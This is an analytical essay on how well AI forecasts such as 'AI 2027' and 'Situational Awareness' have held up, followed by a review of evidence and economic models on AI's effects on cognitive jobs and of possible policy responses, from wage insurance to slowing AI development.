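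Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from the forecast's first three years.

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

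(The post's totals for the last two columns, 8 and 6, are addition errors.) The share of predictions that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when forecasting further ahead. Kokotajlo predicted the size of the largest training run in 2024 well, but wrongly expected AI hype to fade that year. The grader thought he predicted technology better than its social effects, and underestimated how capable AI would become.

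This is an impressive result for a detailed story written in 2021, but one person graded it in about an hour, relying mostly on intuition. Kokotajlo also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score.

People noticed this scenario because it turned out well. If 1,000 people each made ten predictions by tossing a coin, there would be a 62% chance that at least one got all ten right. *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts that few people remember. One person expected AI to score 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025, but the best score by then was 37%. Another expected that within six months, a small model that learns continuously would match GPT-4.

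Kokotajlo's predictions were specific enough that luck is unlikely to explain the whole record. Still, a forecaster picked out for past success will probably do somewhat worse next time. *AI 2027* is a fairer test than the 2021 scenario, which Astral Codex Ten used to introduce it. Kokotajlo was already well known when *AI 2027* appeared, so nobody could select it afterwards for being right.

### How AI 2027 is doing

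In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared 15 measurable quantities with their values in the scenario, and expressed each result as a percentage of the scenario's pace. If something takes six months in the scenario and nine in reality, the pace is 67%. They put overall progress at roughly 65%. By July they had more data and thought 75% was closer, and in August they gave a range of roughly 70–90%.

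The predictions in AI 2027 have varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The leading American AI company was up to two months ahead of its American rivals, instead of the predicted three to nine.

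In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The table extends that timetable for different paces of progress, counting from April 2025, when the scenario was published.

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (as written) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
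| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |

These dates assume one pace applies to the whole scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and hiring to slow, which moved their 65% case to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The clearest misses in the August grading concerned China and the public. In the scenario, the Chinese government has pulled the country's AI projects together by mid-2026, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this. The group said its biggest error was about how much attention the public pays to AI. The poll it had chosen showed no rise in concern, though it wondered whether the poll was a poor measure. AI Digest's respondents had also overestimated public attention to AI in 2025. The scenario also has the leading company secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by mid-2026, but the group thought neither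 Anthropic nor OpenAI was secure even against current AI agents.

An independent tracker follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. About a year after publication, it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule and 10 as on track, a total of 27, or 51%. Another 4 were behind, 13 were "emerging" and 9 were not yet testable. Excluding the last two groups, 27 of 31 predictions, or 87%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. But "on track" is a judgement about something that hasn't happened yet, and only 26% of the 53 predictions had come true. The person who runs the tracker noticed that predictions about risks often came true early, while predictions about capabilities fell behind schedule. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before Agent-2 reaches similar hacking ability in the scenario.

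FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) comes from forecasters who worked on the original timelines and expected slower progress than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. They had thought the AI 2027 scenario farfetched, but a year later they found an unnerving number of parallels with real events and moved their median forecast for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031. Some of the parallels are loose. For example, AI companies in the scenario push out employees who sympathise with AI safety, and FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon designating an entire company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. A long story has many details that could loosely match real events, and readers don't usually count the ones that don't match.

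### What one figure for pace hides

The overall pace depends on how one averages the results. Seven of the 15 predictions in February concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 equally gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category because they were less sure what a given amount of computing power would achieve than how much there would be. That is a good reason, and averaging this way also lowered their own grade. In August, however, they dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. This removed the scenario's bad miss on SWE-bench and may account for some of the rise in the overall pace.

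Whether growth in AI time horizons is ahead of or behind the forecast depends on the comparison curve. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the forecasters originally published, which contained an error.

The worst grade was for uplift in AI research, at 17% of the predicted pace. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland said they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the story. Suppose they had originally put it at 1.2x and predicted 1.4x by now, but it had really risen from 1.05x to 1.23x. The actual rise of 0.18 would be close to the predicted 0.2, but because they had overestimated the starting level, the rise measured from 1.2x would be only 0.03, or 15% of the prediction.

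Yet by November the same group estimated that AI's speedup of progress, which uplift should produce, was five months ahead of the scenario. A change from far behind to well ahead within nine months is hard to believe, so the group probably doesn't know where its most important variable stands relative to the scenario. The August grading came before METR's report on Anthropic, so it doesn't settle the question.

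Self-grading is a weakness, although the group has published its choices and reported unflattering results. The outside evaluations are not fully independent either. The person who graded the 2021 scenario changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, the AI Futures Project helped write the analysis of AI Digest's survey, and the tracker uses the project's own grades as a reference point. A better test would have outsiders choose the measures and the averaging method in advance, then apply them without knowing which choices favour the scenario.

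### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, followed by an intelligence explosion. Two years later, the creator of an online scorecard graded its eight main predictions:

- **On track (3):** AI outperforming college graduates at knowledge work, growth in effective compute, and enormous investment.
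- **Wrong (1):** open models, which anyone can download, falling far behind the best private ones. The scorecard put them three to six months behind.
- **Still open (2):** AGI by 2027, and a formal US government project to build it.
- **Too early to grade (2):** an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029, and superintelligence giving one country a decisive advantage.

Critics disputed the one "wrong" verdict because the very best models have stayed private. The creator replied that the essay's case for locking down AI companies' secrets assumes a wider gap between private and open models. Unlike most graders, the creator also said in advance what would change the verdict, promising to reopen it if open models fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

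Aschenbrenner also expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?* (2026), an evaluation carried out mostly by Claude, found a rate of at most $60 billion in March and called this the essay's clearest miss. One reader objected that the forecast was off by less than a factor of two with months left, which was not bad. Another thought the essay's central claim was about an arms race between the United States and China, and saw no evidence of one.

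All three successes concern the build-up to AGI. The essay became famous for predictions that remain unresolved.

### Older forecasts

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and critics often say that it is always about 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, found some support for this in a collection of 95 dated predictions, which most commonly placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts' predictions.

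The second finding was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (2016) traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. When AI Impacts and Armstrong sorted people by occupation, the groups differed:

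| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These differences show only that the experts gave different dates, not that they were more accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* repeated the faulty finding in 2026, ten years after the correction.

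AI Impacts thinks that public predictions lean early, because optimists are more likely to become AI researchers and optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. A survey from the 1970s fits this explanation. Several well-known predictions from before 1980 gave dates that were too early, but the survey covered about ten times as many people, and most of the computer scientists in it correctly expected no human-level AI before 2014.

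More recently, forecasters have erred in the other direction. In 2020 Cotra used what was then the most detailed model of the question to estimate when transformative AI would become affordable. A retrospective by Scott Alexander found that Cotra had predicted spending and the price of computation well but had underestimated algorithmic progress. The model assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but they actually improved by about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a fourfold gain, while the actual rate gives a gain of more than 240-fold. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of AlexNet, on which researchers had already found the easy improvements. Cotra had identified algorithmic progress as the least certain input, but the model's dates were still much too late. The AI Futures Model similarly depends on a few guesses about research taste.

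### Does a good record carry over?

A reader of Second Thoughts argued that *AI 2027* tells two stories. In the first, AI keeps improving roughly as it has before. In the second, which starts in early 2027, AI suddenly takes over most office work. The first could come true without the second. Every assessment of its accuracy so far covers the first story, because the second hasn't had time to happen.

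Correct forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue can distinguish between two views of 2027 only if those views predicted different scores and revenue. Suppose people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who don't both gave 60% to the revenue that AI companies reached in 2025. Reaching it is then not evidence for either group over the other. It does count against the view that AI would stagnate, which makes an early Automated Coder (AC) more plausible. According to the original Second Thoughts article, the two views make similar predictions until very capable AI exists. Lifland expects useful evidence before then, but worries that people will overlook it because none of it will be decisive.

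The tournament also gives little reason to expect accurate short-term forecasters to be better at judging long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. But many of the short-term questions weren't about AI, so people who forecast AI accurately might still be better at judging an AI transition.

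Someone who has repeatedly and correctly predicted how quickly AI companies would improve their models probably understands those companies well, which should help them predict when the companies will automate coding. It helps less with predicting how much harder new ideas will be to find once AI does all the research, because nobody has yet been able to check such a prediction against what happened.

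### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect whether it comes true. Chip companies adopted Moore's law as a shared target, which helped keep it true. A forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 could similarly attract investment that makes it arrive sooner, or it could frighten people into slowing development.

The AI Futures Project's campaign for a slowdown aims at the second result. Axios reported that the project's July proposal would slow research, make AI companies more transparent, and spread power among more companies and countries. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to the project. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz endorses a request by 1,224 employees of AI companies for the US government to support tools that could slow automated AI development. The employees want the tools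 ready but are not calling for a slowdown now.

If such efforts succeed, an early forecast may look wrong because people believed it. The group avoids this by forecasting only what will happen if nobody substantially slows development. But over many such forecasts, this condition would make people who expect fast progress look less accurate than they are. Governments and companies are most likely to slow development if AI is advancing alarmingly fast, and then the forecast isn't scored. If progress is disappointing, nobody slows it, and the forecast counts as a failure.

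It would help if forecasters who assume no slowdown also published an unconditional probability, which others could score whatever governments do. Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 5% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The unconditional chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 5%, or 43.5%. Others could also score the 30% separately.

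### What the end of 2027 will show

Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in February that by the end of 2026 it would be hard to know with much confidence whether a takeoff would begin in 2027. In early December, that guess looked right. The end of 2027 will provide a direct test of whether a takeoff begins that year, but one result would be stronger evidence than the other.

Suppose one forecaster gives a SAR by then a 50% chance, another gives it 5%, and a reader trusts the two equally beforehand. If a SAR arrives, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 10 to 1 (50% against 5%), and the reader should put 91% on the first. If none arrives by then, the evidence favours the second by only 1.9 to 1 (95% against 50%), and the reader should put 66% on the second.

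The Brier score makes the second case look more decisive than it is. If no SAR arrives in 2027, the cautious forecaster who said 5% scores 0.0025 and the one who said 50% scores 0.25, which is a hundred times worse. Journalists might then write in January 2028 that the early forecasts had failed, but the lack of a SAR would be only mild evidence against someone who had said 50%, and strong evidence, 19 to 1, against someone who had said 95%.

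Several questions can give more evidence than one about whose view of AI is more accurate, provided that the forecasters disagree about them. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave each of the four AI outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. The true figure is much smaller, because all four outcomes depended on language models improving faster than expected, which makes them closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Forecasters who want the outcomes in 2027 to settle more of their disagreement would need to choose questions now that don't all depend on the same thing, such as how often agents succeed at real research tasks, how fast models improve in fields where results are hard to check, and how much progress a company makes when its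 supply of chips stops growing.

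## What employment data and economic models say about cognitive work

Employers would have to buy a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), trust it and reorganise work around it before it changed many people's jobs. A jump in capability in 2027 could therefore leave employment almost unchanged that year. AI's measured effect on jobs has so far been small, and the clearest sign of it is among people starting their careers.

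### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for US employers, to follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, and compares the groups' employment since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

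Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11% since 2022 in the two most exposed groups and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

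This gap arose because firms in the sample hired fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it as an aid. That pattern is some evidence that AI is the cause, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce it.

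Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured AI's effect. When they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. This could mean that something else has hurt graduates. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect.

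The occupations most exposed to AI had also boomed during the pandemic. Since mid-2020, their employment of young workers has fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed occupations, but the first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom.

The size of the gap also depends on the data source. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the 2-point estimate was not clearly different from zero. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration. The decline therefore looks real in office industries, but the 19% figure shouldn't be applied to the whole economy.

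### Why Danish researchers found so little

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, customer support and accounting. The researchers then used official registers to compare how monthly earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for workers who used chatbots and those who didn't.

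The average effect on both was close to zero, and the estimates rule out anything larger than 2%. Even people who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, earned no more than they otherwise would have. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut total hours or employ a smaller share of young people.

Early-career employment fell in several occupations exposed to AI in Denmark, as in the United States. Early-career workers' share of employment dropped by about 0.6 percentage points in roughly two years. But Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use could account for at most 0.14 points of that drop.

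The American study compares exposed occupations with less exposed ones, whether or not a firm uses AI, while the Danish study compares adopters with non-adopters in the same occupation. If every employer hired fewer juniors because it expected AI to improve, the American study would show a gap and the Danish one would not. The same would happen if the cause were something else that affected all office jobs.

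The Danish data also end in December 2024, when adopting AI usually meant giving staff a chatbot. Coding agents that finish long tasks came later. Timing can't be the whole explanation, though, because the ADP sample already showed a large gap by 2024. Repeating the Danish comparison with data from 2026 would show whether firms that use agents heavily have started to behave differently.

The Danish workers' jobs did change. About 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones, such as checking AI output. Employers can adopt a good deal of AI in this way before it affects headcount, which is a reason to expect changes in employment to lag behind gains in AI capability.

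### The latest US figures

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). But unemployment fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. People who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the rate can stay low while young people struggle to find a first job.

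The fall in jobs is equally weak evidence about AI. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, most of which a language model can't do, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connected the slowdown to interest rates and inflation. The monthly figures are also imprecise. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October totals.

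Job counts by occupation are more relevant to the question. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *E-13. Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker* compares the counts for the third quarter of 2026 with those from a year earlier.

| Occupation | 2025 (millions) | 2026 (millions) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 163.7 | 163.0 | −0.4% |
| Management and professional | 70.8 | 71.6 | +1.2% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.8 | 7.0 | +3.0% |
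| Legal | 1.9 | 1.8 | −9.5% |
| Arts, design, sports and media | 3.6 | 3.4 | −5.5% |
| Office support | 16.5 | 16.2 | −1.8% |
| Construction and extraction | 8.7 | 8.1 | −7.6% |

Employment in construction, where AI can do very little of the work, fell nearly as much as employment in legal work, so AI may not be the cause of the legal decline. These are survey estimates, and the bureau changed its population figures in January, so estimates for small groups can change a lot for no economic reason. Computing jobs, where AI is strongest, increased. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that employers were also advertising more vacancies in finance and professional services in October. Vacancies are a weak signal, however, because AI makes it easier to post jobs that employers have no firm plan to fill.

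Irwin also reported that the layoff rate held steady in October. But layoff figures don't show why people lost their jobs, and they don't count jobs that employers left unfilled, where the payroll study found the effect.

### How fast employers could change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They see such delays as problems to work on, and suggest asking how to speed up drug testing itself.

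They also doubt that capability is as general as benchmarks suggest, and see a "growing chasm" between work that a computer can check and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. An employer who relied on benchmark scores would therefore overestimate how many jobs AI could take over.

The main reply is that AI can spread much faster than earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Factory owners had to rewire and eventually redesign their buildings to get the full benefit of electricity, but anyone with a computer can open a chatbot. Humlum and Vestergaard note that workers have taken up chatbots faster than any other new technology. The share of US workers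 using generative AI has approached 50%.

Workers can start using chatbots quickly on their own, but regular use depends on what their employers do, as Kapoor and colleagues would predict. At Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one for work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged their use, provided company chatbots and offered training, the figures were 93% and 28%.

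More capable AI could weaken the argument that adoption will be slow, because it could be easier to adopt. A company has to redesign work around a chatbot that helps with only parts of a job. An agent that could do the whole job, using the same email and software as the person it replaced, would require far less redesign. New firms could also build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. Delays would still be long wherever the law requires a human, mistakes have serious consequences, or the work involves physical processes. After a jump in capability, jobs in online customer support might change within months, while jobs in hospitals might take many years to change.

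### What happens to wages as automation spreads

Even if employers adopt AI as fast as it improves, wages need not fall steadily. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled the path to full automation in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, people can do every task, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. Producing anything requires a mix of tasks, and plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

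With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, a share m of tasks automated, K machines and L workers, output is:

output = 1 / (m²/K + (1 − m)²/L)

This holds as long as there are fewer workers for each task people do than machines for each automated task. A "machine" is enough equipment to replace one worker at an automated task. The wage is the extra output from one more worker, and in the table it equals 1 for a worker with no machines.

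| Tasks automated | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Wages rise at first because machines make the automated tasks plentiful. Production is then limited by the tasks that still need people, so an extra worker on those tasks adds a lot to output. The same kind of bottleneck could slow an intelligence explosion, but here workers benefit because their labor is the scarce input.

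When only a few tasks are left for people, all workers compete for them and labour stops being scarce. With ten machines per worker, going from 70% to 90% automation cuts the wage by about three-quarters, even though output rises by about half. Workers' share of income falls from 65% to 11%, and the owners of the machines receive the rest. At full automation, a worker's wage equals the income from one machine.

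The two columns differ so much because, in Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on how fast tasks are automated compared with how fast companies build machines. If companies build enough machines, wages can keep rising until very late in the transition. A sudden transition is dangerous for wages because new software could make many more tasks automatable within months, while chip factories and data centres take years to build. If there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do, wages may never collapse.

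In the model, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks immediately, with no retraining or time out of work. In reality, an accountant can't become a nurse in a week, so some people could end up much worse off even while the average wage rose.

### Telephone operators

The replacement of American telephone operators shows what can happen to people who have to find other work. Connecting calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early 20th century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network. Cities automated at different times, so James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), could compare women in cities that had automated with women in cities that had not yet.

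Women who were already operators lost the most. Ten years later, they were more likely than operators elsewhere to have stopped working or to be in a lower-paid occupation. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards were no less likely to have a job, because secretarial and service work grew enough to replace the lost positions.

Automatic telephone switches had existed since the 1890s, decades before most operators lost their jobs to them. Adoption was slow nationally, but once a city changed over, most of its operator jobs disappeared quickly.

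So far, AI has had almost the opposite effect on workers from mechanical switching. Experienced people have kept their jobs, and any loss has fallen on newcomers. Newcomers can move into other work more easily, as the young women of the 1920s and 1930s did, but only if there are jobs for them. Those women could become secretaries because mechanical switches could not do that work. An AI that matched experts at virtually all cognitive tasks could do the old office jobs and many of the new ones that might have replaced them.

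### If a fifth of cognitive jobs disappeared

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 164.2 million people in the United States had jobs in October 2026. Management and professional occupations accounted for 44.9% of them, and office support for 9.9%. These two groups give a rough count of 90 million people doing cognitive work, and a fifth of their jobs is about 18 million.

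For comparison, US employers laid off or discharged 1.567 million people in October (Carter, 2026, *Job Market*). The table assumes that unemployment starts at 4.0% and that each displaced person takes six months to find other work.

| | Over two years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost each month | 750,000 | 150,000 |
| As a share of October's layoffs | 48% | 10% |
| Extra people unemployed at any time | 4.5 million | 0.9 million |
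| Unemployment rate | 6.6% | 4.5% |

On the ten-year path, the labour market could probably absorb the displaced workers. Employers hired 5.4 million people in October (Newsroom America, *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October*, 2026), so 150,000 extra job seekers a month would be a small addition. The two-year path would resemble a recession. Displaced workers would probably need more than six months to find new jobs, because so many people with similar skills would be looking at once. Unemployment would reach about 9% if they took a year, and would exceed 14% if none of the 18 million found work.

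Employers could also make these cuts with few layoffs. About 3.2 million Americans, or about 2% of everyone employed, quit their jobs in June, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* (2026). If cognitive workers quit at that rate, roughly 1.8 million do so each month. Employers could follow the two-year path by leaving about two in five of those jobs unfilled, or the ten-year path by leaving one in twelve unfilled. On the two-year path, this would work only for a while, because people stop quitting when they can't find another job. Employers would then have to lay people off.

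Even if every job lost on the ten-year path were a layoff, that would add only 150,000 layoffs a month, which would be hard to detect in the layoff figures. Monthly layoffs fell by more than that between June and October, from 1.8 million to less than 1.6 million. The two-year path would become obvious within months, probably first as a collapse in hiring for office jobs.

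## How societies might respond

If a government waited until job losses were obvious, it could still send people money within weeks, but retraining them or negotiating a treaty with China would take longer. How soon a response can start therefore matters as much as how well it works. Responses can protect people's incomes, slow employers' use of AI, or slow the development of AI itself.

### Protecting incomes

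The starting times in this table are rough and assume that the necessary law has already passed.

| Response | Time to start | If many occupations lose jobs at once |
|---|---|---|
| One-off payments | Weeks | Still work, at great expense |
| Larger unemployment benefits | Weeks to months | Still work until people's entitlement runs out |
| Wage insurance | Months | Works only if there are other jobs to take |
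| Retraining | A year or more | Works only if someone knows which jobs will last |
| Public ownership of AI companies | Years | Works if the companies' profits grow |

Unemployment insurance already exists, so governments can expand it quickly. Most US states normally pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. But people who have never had a job usually can't claim them, and in the payroll data the job losses so far have fallen on young people whom firms did not hire.

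Wage insurance supports people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. A US programme for workers displaced by foreign trade paid those aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2015). Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $42,000 a year would get $4,000 a year.

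The best evaluation is *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024), which uses data on 76,500 workers to compare people who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with people who were just under. Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the next two years, but this difference had disappeared after four. Over those four years, workers just too young to qualify earned about $69,000 in total. Eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, mostly because they found work sooner. The programme more than paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits.

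Hyman and colleagues warn that this might change if the programme covered a much larger share of displaced workers. Searching harder helps a few people fill vacancies sooner, but if millions did it, many would be competing for the same jobs. It is encouraging that the programme worked about equally well in areas of high and low unemployment, but no area in the data had lost work across most office occupations at once. A Canadian trial with a more generous subsidy had only modest effects, partly because many people couldn't find a full-time job within the required 26 weeks. After a jump in AI capability, far more people could miss such a deadline.

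The US trade programme also paid for retraining. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used the fact that some officials approved cases more readily than others, so approval was partly luck. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but their yearly advantage had faded by the end. Muhlhausen (2013), in *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites a 2012 Mathematica evaluation as evidence that the programme was ineffective. Hyman's method is more convincing, because people who enter retraining may have worse prospects than others who look similar on paper.

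Retraining is also slow and fairly expensive. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, put average training costs at $13,623 per person in the trade programme, compared with $2,861 in the ordinary programme for displaced workers. At the higher figure, retraining the 18 million people in the earlier job-loss example would cost about $245 billion. By the time these workers finished, AI might be able to do their new jobs too. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used data from Virginia and found that wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects, which favours wage insurance where jobs are available.

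Cash payments help people even when there are no jobs for them. In a US trial led by the economist Eva Vivalt, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. Those who received $1,000 worked only an hour or two less each week than the comparison group, so they kept most of the benefit. Paying the same amount to 18 million displaced people would cost $216 billion a year. Paying it to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, close to half of all federal spending. A trial with 1,000 recipients can't show what effects the taxes needed to fund that would have.

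A collapse in wages would also cut US government revenue just as more people needed help, because most of that revenue comes from people's pay. The government could instead tax profits or the use of AI, or own part of the AI companies. Alaska set up a similar public fund for oil in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, without any clear fall in overall employment. Taking existing shares would be quicker than building up a fund. *More and more US employees back forcing AI companies to transfer half* (Cawley, 2026) reported growing support for moving half of AI companies' stock into a public wealth fund. The companies would probably challenge such a law in court, and the fund would be worth little if competition kept their profits low.

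### What the pandemic showed

The United States passed its main pandemic relief law on 27 March 2020, and the first payments of up to $1,200 reached bank accounts about two weeks later. The same law added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Congress chose a flat amount because many states' computer systems were too old to calculate a percentage of each person's wage. As a result, most unemployed workers could receive more than they had earned before. Others waited months for overloaded state offices to process their claims.

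Fast payments also attracted fraud. The US Government Accountability Office estimated that fraudsters took $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits, or 11–15% of the total. Help sent through employers was often poorly targeted. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that only 23–34% of the $800 billion Paycheck Protection Program went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs.

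A government could avoid some of these problems by modernising its payment systems before it needs them. The harder problem is how long support might have to last. Governments borrowed heavily for temporary pandemic relief because they expected people to return to work, but jobs lost to AI might never come back.

### Slowing adoption

Professional licences, union contracts and rules about responsibility can limit how quickly employers replace people with AI, whereas income support does not. Many of these limits are already in force.

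About a fifth of US workers hold an occupational licence. In 2025 Illinois prohibited AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as administration. Other states could do the same for medicine or law within one legislative session. But licences don't protect most programmers or office staff. They can also keep prices high for patients and clients who would have been happy with a cheaper service.

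Unions can negotiate limits on AI in particular industries. After a strike of nearly five months in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI or treat its output as a writer's work. But only about one in ten US workers belongs to a union, and strikes work only while employers still need the strikers, so workers have to win these limits before AI can do their jobs.

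Other rules require a person to take responsibility for decisions. European data protection law, for example, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to have a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect them. Such rules protect the public more than jobs. Suppose an official who used to decide ten cases a day now approves 100 recommendations from an AI. Nine out of ten such jobs could disappear without breaking the rule, and the remaining officials would have less than five minutes for each case, too little to catch many mistakes.

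All these limits apply to ordinary employers. An AI company could still use its models for AI research, so limits on adoption would barely slow an intelligence explosion.

### Slowing the development of AI

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as one of several first steps towards the rules he wants governments to adopt. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in *Amodei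 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym, 2026).

Anthropic's six-week delay in training will probably have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms during the six weeks, so the model they start training in January will benefit. By this estimate, the delay is far too small to count as the "substantial deliberate slowdown" that the group's forecasts exclude.

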